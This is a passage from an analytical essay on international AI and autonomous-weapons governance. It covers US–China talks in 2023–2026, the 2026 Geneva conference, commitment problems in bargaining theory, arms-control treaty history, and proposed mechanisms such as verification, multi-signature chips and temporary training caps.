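McBride and Thierer cited China's refusal in Seoul as evidence that countries without liberal values were unlikely to join agreements on AI. Seventeen months later, in A Coruña, Spain, the United States also refused to join a declaration. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it had complained that too many international efforts promoted burdensome regulation and "vague 'codes of conduct'". So a leading power may prefer declarations to treaties and still reject a declaration, particularly one written by middle powers.

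American votes on autonomous weapons in the General Assembly moved the same way. In December 2023 the Assembly called for work on the problem by 152 votes to four. The United States voted in favour, Russia and India voted against, and China abstained. A similar resolution passed a year later by 166 to three, again with American support. In December 2025 the vote was 164 to six, and the United States voted against, alongside Russia, Israel and North Korea. The American administration had changed between the last two votes, and because the resolutions do not bind, the new administration could reverse the country's position without withdrawing from any agreement.

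### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The states that wanted a binding rule had hoped to get one through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiaries and blinding lasers. Its members met in Geneva in November 2026 to review it. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) explains that a group of government experts had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons, but not on whether it would be legally binding.

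Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays a Reuters report, around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. None of the seven sponsors is a leading military power, so they would give up very little under a ban, and the opponents included the states that would lose the most.

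The 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objector can stop a proposal. On 21 November they agreed only to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument that might carry no legal obligations, according to the *Guardian*'s account in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). The experts have two years to develop it and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026.

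Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). Both reactions are fair, because the parties have a mandate to write an instrument for the first time, but the same consensus rule will apply.

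According to the reports, Russian objections were mostly to blame. It is hard to tell how firmly the United States would have resisted alone, because under a consensus rule, once one government uses its veto, the others don't need to use theirs.

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate without the consensus rule. InfoCom, a Greek news site, reported that some observers and former military officers think states should prepare for a process outside the UN framework. Campaigners against landmines took this route in the 1990s, when talks under the same convention produced rules that many governments thought too weak. They got a binding ban in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. The United States followed much of the ban as a matter of policy for years, then agreed in 2024 to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could be strict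 and binding on its members without binding the leading military powers.

### Washington and Beijing, 2023 to 2025

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, according to a history by Fudan University in Shanghai. The two sides seem to have had different aims at the first round, in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* argues that Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risks, while Beijing saw the talks more as a way to steady the whole relationship.

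In November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached when the paper was written. The statement is more precise than most declarations because it concerns one decision, but it does not cover software that might detect an attack and recommend a response. It also added nothing to American policy, since the United States had already promised in its 2022 nuclear policy review to keep a human in the loop.

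Neither government could check the other's compliance, but this matters less than usual because each has its own reasons not to let software start a nuclear war. The Lima statement therefore resembles the 1963 declarations on bombs in orbit, and it would probably be the easiest to turn into a treaty of everything the two countries have agreed on AI.

The Geneva talks show the drawback of informality. Neither the channel nor the State Department post whose holder had helped lead it survived the change of American administration. No agreement obliged the United States to keep talking, so China could not accuse it of breaking one.

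### The revival of 2026

Trump and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Expectations for the first talks, in September, were low. Beforehand, the consultant Paul Triolo thought the two sides might manage to agree on what counts as a frontier AI model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. A Chinese scholar quoted by the newsletter AI Safety in China called a sweeping framework "unrealistic". She recommended narrow steps on risks both countries plainly share, such as exchanges on testing and a way to communicate about incidents, since one side could mistake a malfunctioning system for a deliberate attack.

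When Xi came to Washington later that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. They published separate texts, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets out together. The wording is nearly identical, except that the American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese text uses "AI". The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's Foreign Ministry said only that it respected the American wording. Treaty negotiators would at least have had to agree on a shared meaning.

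It was also unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026)). Trump had written before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too (AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)).

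The rules on reporting nuclear accidents are a precedent for turning a channel like this into law. In 1985 the IAEA issued voluntary guidelines on warning neighbouring countries about radioactive releases. In April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl exploded, and the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days. By September governments had signed a binding convention on early notification, and it took effect in October. Even then, they left each state to decide whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. An AI channel might become binding in the same way, but probably only after a disaster. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that he expected AI mistakes to keep killing people until a catastrophic one forced everyone to reconsider.

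### What was agreed in Shenzhen?

The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two descriptions Bessent gave of the Shenzhen understanding. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, then that no "major military operation" should begin without a person involved. The first version would rule out a drone that picks its own targets, but the second would allow an officer to order an attack by a thousand such drones, because a human would have launched the operation.

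The second reading fits American policy much better. In Geneva that same week, the United States opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the armed forces' use of AI and drones (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*).

It is also uncertain how far China shares Bessent's account. The official Chinese report, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi asked both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, but it does not mention military decisions. This omission is weak evidence of disagreement, because the report also left out subjects the two countries have certainly been arguing about. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand*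 (2026) points out that it did not mention the trade truce, rare earths or chip controls.

On the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a declaration of four short points, which Xinhua published as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). They repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a sentence Reagan and Gorbachev had agreed in 1985, and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The declaration could have included a line on human control of military AI, but it does not mention AI at all. Perhaps Russia objected, or perhaps the understanding was too loose to write down.

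Bessent insisted that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition", but said in the same interview that the United States must stay ahead. A new American rule restricting China's access to advanced chips took effect on the day the two presidents met. Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing, told Global Times (*Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026) that Washington seems to want the two countries to manage risks together while it keeps its technological advantage. Nonbinding declarations suit that aim because they can reduce some dangers without reducing the American lead.

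### What the two governments have put in writing

American policy statements come close to ruling out binding international limits. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in January 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not ban such weapons, and the department can change it without other countries' consent. In 2021 American diplomats proposed a nonbinding code of conduct for these weapons as an alternative to a treaty. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI".

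Trump has since sounded a little more flexible. Frudd reports that after the Shenzhen summit Trump said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", provided they did not destroy trillions of dollars of value. He said the two countries would work on these together and had agreed on some "joint guardrails". Nothing in the remarks Frudd reports indicates that those guardrails are legally binding.

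China's documents express more support for binding rules, but on terms that would restrict China little. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, it asked countries, "especially major countries", to refrain from seeking absolute military advantage. A country that is behind has an obvious interest in that principle. China has also said since 2018 that it supports a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. But in a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks, it listed the features of an unacceptable weapon, including that it could not be stopped once started and would kill indiscriminately. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, so a ban on those terms would restrict almost nobody.

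Neither government has offered in writing to limit how capable its own AI may become. The closest American step is domestic and also voluntary. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with Trump at the White House, promising internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called it "morally binding", but a company that ignored it would break no law. Washington therefore couldn't offer the accord to Beijing as proof that American laboratories had accepted a limit.

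## Can a dominant state make its promise credible?

If the United States went beyond the voluntary accord of September 2026 and signed a treaty limiting its own AI, China's leaders would still have to guess whether Washington would keep the treaty once it was strong enough to ignore it. If they thought it would not, they might reject terms that looked generous at signing. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides want fails because one cannot assure the other that it will keep the deal later.

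### Why a generous offer can fail

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explained why a state whose power is growing has trouble making a credible promise. It would gladly promise its rival a permanent fair share, because a war would do it more harm. But no higher authority can enforce the promise, and once the rising state is stronger it can demand more. The rival foresees this and may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

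*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) traces several kinds of conflict, from preventive wars to coups, to the same mechanism. Suppose two states share benefits worth 1 a year. A conflict would destroy a tenth of them for good, and the winner would take the rest. While each state has an even chance of winning, each can expect 0.45 a year from fighting, so both would rather split the benefits equally and get 0.5. But suppose the first state's chance of winning will soon rise to 80%. It could then expect 0.72 from fighting and would have no reason to settle for less, so its rival can count on at most 0.28. A rival that cares enough about the future will fight today for 0.45, although both states would prefer the equal split.

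If d is the share that conflict destroys and Δ is the rise in the growing state's chance of winning, a sufficiently patient rival fights when

Δ × (1 − d) > d

If conflict would destroy 10% of everything, a rise of more than 11 percentage points is enough to prompt a preventive war. If it would destroy half, no rise is enough, which fits the absence of preventive wars between nuclear powers.

This can lead to war even if neither side is greedy or ill-informed. In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later more than it fears an attack. German leaders in 1914 worried that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans. A Russian promise not to would have been worthless, because Austria would have had to give way anyway once Russia was stronger.

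*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on LessWrong, applies the argument to a state close to building superintelligence, and argues that the commitment problem adds to a significant risk of war before it gets there. The formula may understate the difficulty, because it assumes that conflict is equally destructive now and later, whereas a decisive advantage would also let its holder fight with few losses. If a war today would destroy half of everything, a rival with even odds can expect only 0.25 from fighting, and the formula predicts peace. But if the leader will later be able to win for certain with almost no destruction, the rival can count on almost nothing after that, so it does better by fighting now. For a follower in AI, "fighting" can also mean racing on or sabotaging the leader's data centres. Both are less destructive than war, so a smaller shift in power would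 make the follower refuse a deal.

Promises about how a state will use its power are the hardest to make credible. If the United States built the strongest AI and promised never to threaten anyone with it, China would have to trust that promise just when the United States least needed China's goodwill. By contrast, under a cap on AI training, the balance of power shifts slowly as long as both sides comply. The trailing state then mainly has to worry about how far ahead the leader could get if it left the agreement, before the trailing state responded.

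A follower's own concessions can also create the problem. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, and the refusal led to a war with heavy losses. Fearon thinks one of the main reasons the Finns refused was that they expected Stalin to use the islands to press for more. A Chinese government that broke up its best research teams before the United States had given up anything would face the risk the Finns feared, because it would be less able to resist further demands.

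### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 to 2002

The United States made a promise of this kind when it agreed to limit its anti-ballistic missiles. It kept the promise for thirty years and then withdrew. Anti-ballistic missiles shoot down incoming warheads. A country that could stop retaliation could strike first in safety, so each superpower had reason to fear the other's defenses. By the late 1960s the Soviet Union was building a system around Moscow. The American equivalent, Safeguard, survived in the Senate by a single vote in August 1969. Many American scientists thought an attacker could add warheads more cheaply than a defender could add interceptors.

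Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the treaty on 26 May 1972. It let each side defend two areas, reduced to one in 1974, with up to 100 interceptors per area, and forbade a nationwide defence. The United States finished its one site, in North Dakota, in 1975 and shut it down within months. It had given up a nationwide defence that it could not yet build well and that Congress did not want to pay for. The treaty also restricted technology that neither side had developed, which is partly why Finke compares it with a cap on AI.

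The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had no end date. Either party could leave on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests, and it had to say what the events were. Two weeks before the signing, the American negotiator, Gerard Smith, had said that the United States could have grounds to withdraw if the two sides did not agree on fuller limits on offensive weapons within five years. The five years passed without such an agreement, and the United States stayed in the treaty.

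Staying in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty became harder for the United States once President Reagan wanted a missile defence partly based in space. In October 1985 his administration announced a new reading of the treaty that would have allowed it to test such weapons. Senators who had studied the negotiating record objected, Congress refused to fund tests that broke the old reading, and the Clinton administration formally returned to that reading in 1993. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union had built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty forbade one, and it admitted the violation in 1989. In those years each side could still respond to a breach by the other with one of its own.

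By 2001 the Soviet Union had been gone for ten years, and the United States spent several times as much on its armed forces as any other country. Congress had made national missile defence official policy in 1999, with the Senate voting 97 to three in favour. President George W. Bush tried to persuade Russia to drop the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty jointly, and when that failed he gave notice on 13 December 2001 that the United States would withdraw. In a statement that Finke quotes, he said the treaty hindered defences against "future terrorist or rogue-state missile attacks". The treaty ended on 13 June 2002.

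Withdrawal did the United States little harm at first. The Russian president, Vladimir Putin, called it a mistake but said it did not threaten his country. In May 2002, before the withdrawal took effect, he signed a new treaty with Bush to reduce deployed warheads. The day after the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty ended, Russia declared that it would not be bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that had never taken effect. It would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads, the Russian weapons that American planners feared most.

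The later harm from the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is harder to measure. In March 2018 Putin presented a set of new weapons as Russia's answer to the withdrawal, including a glider that manoeuvres at high speed, but Russia might have built some of them anyway. The benefits of withdrawing were modest. By the end of 2017 the United States had 44 interceptors for defending its territory, fewer than the 100 the treaty had allowed at a single site, although the treaty would not have let it use them to defend the whole country. The interceptors have hit their targets in little more than half of their tests.

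The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty when Russia was weakest, which fits the commitment problem. Other parts of the case fit less well, because the United States left lawfully and said it was building missile defenses against North Korea and Iran, not Russia. Russia also still had thousands of warheads and had never relied on the American promise for its survival. A state behind in AI that stopped developing it in return for a similar promise would be much more exposed.

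### Two treaties that ended after 2018

In 2014 the Obama administration accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Russia denied it. The first Trump administration gave six months' notice of withdrawal in February 2019, with the support of the NATO allies. American officials also pointed to China, which had never joined the treaty and had hundreds of missiles of the banned type. On 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States tested a land-based cruise missile that would have violated it. In 2024 the United States sent a launcher for such missiles to the Philippines, and Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. In 2025 Russia dropped its voluntary promise not to deploy intermediate-range missiles.

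New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and allowed 18 inspections a year. In February 2021, two days before it was due to lapse, the two governments extended it for five years, the only extension it permitted. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023 but said that Russia would keep to the limits. In September 2025 he offered to keep to them for another year if the United States did the same. Trump called it a good idea, but no agreement followed.

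The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and for the first time since 1994, no treaty in force capped either country's long-range nuclear weapons. Trump said he wanted experts to work on a better treaty. The declaration that Trump, Putin and Xi issued in November promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but did not promise any limits.

Neither treaty ended because the United States had become dominant. Suspected cheating and a rival outside the agreement were enough to end the first, and the second ended without anyone withdrawing. An AI agreement would face both dangers, so a follower can reasonably doubt an American promise even if it doesn't expect the United States ever to gain a decisive advantage.

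### Laws, allies and suppliers

A leading state can try to make its promise believable by ensuring that it would suffer for breaking it. Domestic law is the most obvious way to do this, but American courts have so far been little help. When President Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued, and the Supreme Court threw out the case in 1979 without deciding who has the power to end a treaty. In 2002 a federal judge dismissed a suit by 32 members of the House over the US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

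Congress has tried to limit by law the president's power to leave treaties. A 2019 law required the government to warn Congress 120 days before giving notice that it would leave the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. The Trump administration gave notice in May 2020 without that warning, and the Justice Department later argued that the requirement was unconstitutional. A December 2023 law forbids a president to leave NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. No court has ruled on that law.

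A similar law could protect an AI treaty from a president acting alone. Its advantage over any foreign restraint is that a decisive lead over other states does not by itself give a president power over Congress or the courts. But it would not stop a president and Congress who agreed to leave the treaty, and they might well agree if the country had just become dominant. Aarne and Petrie point out that if AI systems came to do most of a country's fighting, whoever controlled those systems would in practice control the country. A court order enforcing the law might then count for little.

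Allies and suppliers can make it more damaging for a dominant state to leave an agreement. A single Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan make most of the chips. Aarne and Petrie note that no state has a full domestic supply chain for such chips, and suggest that parties to an agreement could spread production so that no state or bloc could make them alone. If the United States then broke its promise, its suppliers could cut it off. Ikenberry thought ties of this kind made a strong state's restraint believable.

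The threat would be slow to work, however, because a leader that left would keep the chips it already had. The suppliers also rely on the United States for protection and for parts of the same supply chain, so they might not dare to cut the country off. A leader with a decisive advantage could force them to keep supplying it, and its AI might help it do without them.

Reputation restrains a state in the same way, but more weakly. In the kind of agreement Finke examines, no party can shut off another's chips, so a great power's main reason to comply would be to protect its reputation. He adds that reputation matters most if states with advanced AI still gain from trading with states that lack it, and that nobody knows whether they will. A country whose AI could make nearly everything it wanted would lose less from a reputation for breaking promises.

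### Early warning

Verification can also restrain a leader by shortening the time in which it would gain from leaving an agreement. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives the United States and China each the right to run its own checks, and requires the treaty's technical staff to share everything they learn with both. It also forbids each side to interfere with the other's satellites and other remote monitoring, in wording borrowed from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. A party that suspects a hidden data centre can request a short-notice inspection, and the host country must open the site within 24 hours of the decision to inspect.

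The treaty's weak point is that its Executive Council must approve inspections by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The other side would learn something from the refusal, but it would have to act on suspicion.

A warning is also useful only to a state that can respond to it. Aarne and Petrie calculate that if each side sees a breach almost at once, the state that breaks the agreement would have to become dominant within hours, which they found implausible in 2025. Their reasoning assumes that the other side still has the chips and researchers to resume the race, and that the breach comes before any state has a decisive advantage. If the leader already had that advantage, a follower could not act on even a perfect report of it.

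### Letting the leader go first

The American and Soviet plans of 1946 each required the other side to take the first risk. A leader could instead give something up first, because its lead lets it bear the loss. Fearon showed that a rising state can gain by limiting its own strength in this way, since a rival that no longer fears being left behind has less reason to attack. He compares this with the old European practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too.

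To be credible, the concession has to be hard to reverse. A pause in training is a poor choice because the leader can quickly resume. Destroying chips is better. Scher and colleagues considered it as a way to lengthen the time a state would need to restart a forbidden project, but they preferred to keep chips running under supervision so that people could go on using today's AI. The leader could also send chips to the follower, which would narrow the gap by reducing the leader's computing power and increasing the follower's.

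In Powell's analysis, bargains break down when power shifts by a large amount at once, so small steps are safer than large ones. If conflict would destroy a tenth of what is at stake, a single step that changes either side's chance of winning by less than about 11 percentage points need not cause a breakdown. But a stronger side can also use small steps to press for one small gain after another, without ever giving its rival a good moment to object.

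If the leader gave up enough in this way, it would never reach a decisive advantage and so would never be in a position to override its promise. A state that already had such an advantage could rebuild the destroyed chips and would still know how to train its models. This method therefore depends on the leader starting early, when it has the most left to gain by refusing.

### Chips that need several signatures

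Aarne and Petrie propose tamper-resistant chips whose rules change only when an agreed group of states signs the change. These chips would hold a leading state to its promise even if it changed its mind. Each set of rules would also expire, perhaps after three months, and the chip would then stop working until it received new ones.

If chips stop working unless every state signs new rules, one state can't easily keep the old rules in place, but any state could shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a majority of the signing states extend the existing rules while they negotiate new ones. With three signing blocs, two could still extort concessions from the third. Another version would let each bloc switch off much of the others' AI hardware. States behind in AI would gain most from this, because they could demand that the leader slow down or share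 its technology.

The chips would have to be genuine, but a manufacturer working for one government might slip altered ones into production. Aarne and Petrie therefore propose that independent laboratories take apart a random sample. If a thousand chips had been altered, testing one in every thousand produced would give the laboratories a 63% chance of finding at least one. Testing one in 200 would raise the chance above 99%.

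Even so, a determined leader could fall back on older chips made before the locks existed, make unlocked ones, or find a flaw in the design. A state with a decisive advantage could more simply order the other states to sign, since their veto over its chips is only as strong as their ability to refuse. For a leader that is ahead but not yet dominant, though, the locks are probably the hardest of these restraints to escape quickly.

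### Is a temporary limit easier to promise?

All of these devices are meant to make a long-term promise believable, but a leading state could offer a short-term one instead. Finke surveyed arms and environmental treaties and found that none set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Most specify only how a dissatisfied member may leave. The table compares the terms of four arms treaties with those he proposes for AI.

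| Agreement | Written duration | Notice to leave | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least until the end of 1936 | Two years | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Six months | The United States left in 2002 |
| Intermediate-range missile treaty, 1987 | Unlimited | Six months | The United States left in 2019 |
| New START, 2010 | Ten years, plus up to five | Three months | It expired in 2026 |
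| Finke's proposal for AI | Five years, plus two if the parties agree | Four months | |

The two fixed-term treaties lasted their full terms, although Russia stopped allowing inspections under one of them. The two unlimited treaties each lasted about thirty years, until the United States wanted to leave. Four cases are too few to support a general rule, but an unlimited term did not make either treaty permanent. A leading state that promises to accept limits for five years can at least roughly foresee its interests over that period.

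Finke emphasises that a fixed date would end the limits whether or not AI had become safe. Companies that expected the limits to lapse could spend the last year preparing to race. The organisation in his plan would therefore use the five years to propose conditions for relaxing the limits, and those conditions would have to deal with AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. He takes the idea from the agreements on the ozone layer, in which governments first committed to research and agreed on binding cuts later. In his version, the limits would apply from the first day and only the conditions for lifting them would come later.

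The parties would have to approve those conditions, and if they could not agree after five years, they could extend the limits by two years or let them end. Since an extension also needs agreement, a government that wanted to race, usually the leader, could end the limits by refusing. Keeping the limits until both sides agreed to lift them would protect the follower much better. But it would also let China hold the United States to the cap indefinitely, and an American president who accepted five years might well refuse that.

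The four-month notice period also favours the leader. Finke chose it with an outsider in mind, and it is shorter than the notice in almost three-quarters of the 86 agreements in a study he cites. If the leader withdrew, the follower would have time to build a large data centre but not to close a seven-month gap. If there were no outsider to fear, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw altogether. Under international law, leaving would then generally be a breach, unless the parties had meant to permit withdrawal or circumstances had changed fundamentally. A breach might embarrass the leader but would not stop it from leaving.

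A temporary limit is therefore easier for the leader to promise and for the follower to believe, but it is worth less to the follower because it only postpones the shift in power. How much less depends on whether China's chips, now far behind Nvidia's, catch up during the five years. If Beijing expects them still to be far behind when the limit ends, it will expect to face the same race from the same position. If it expects to have caught up, the United States will have the commitment problem in reverse, since it will have to worry about what China would do once the limit ended.
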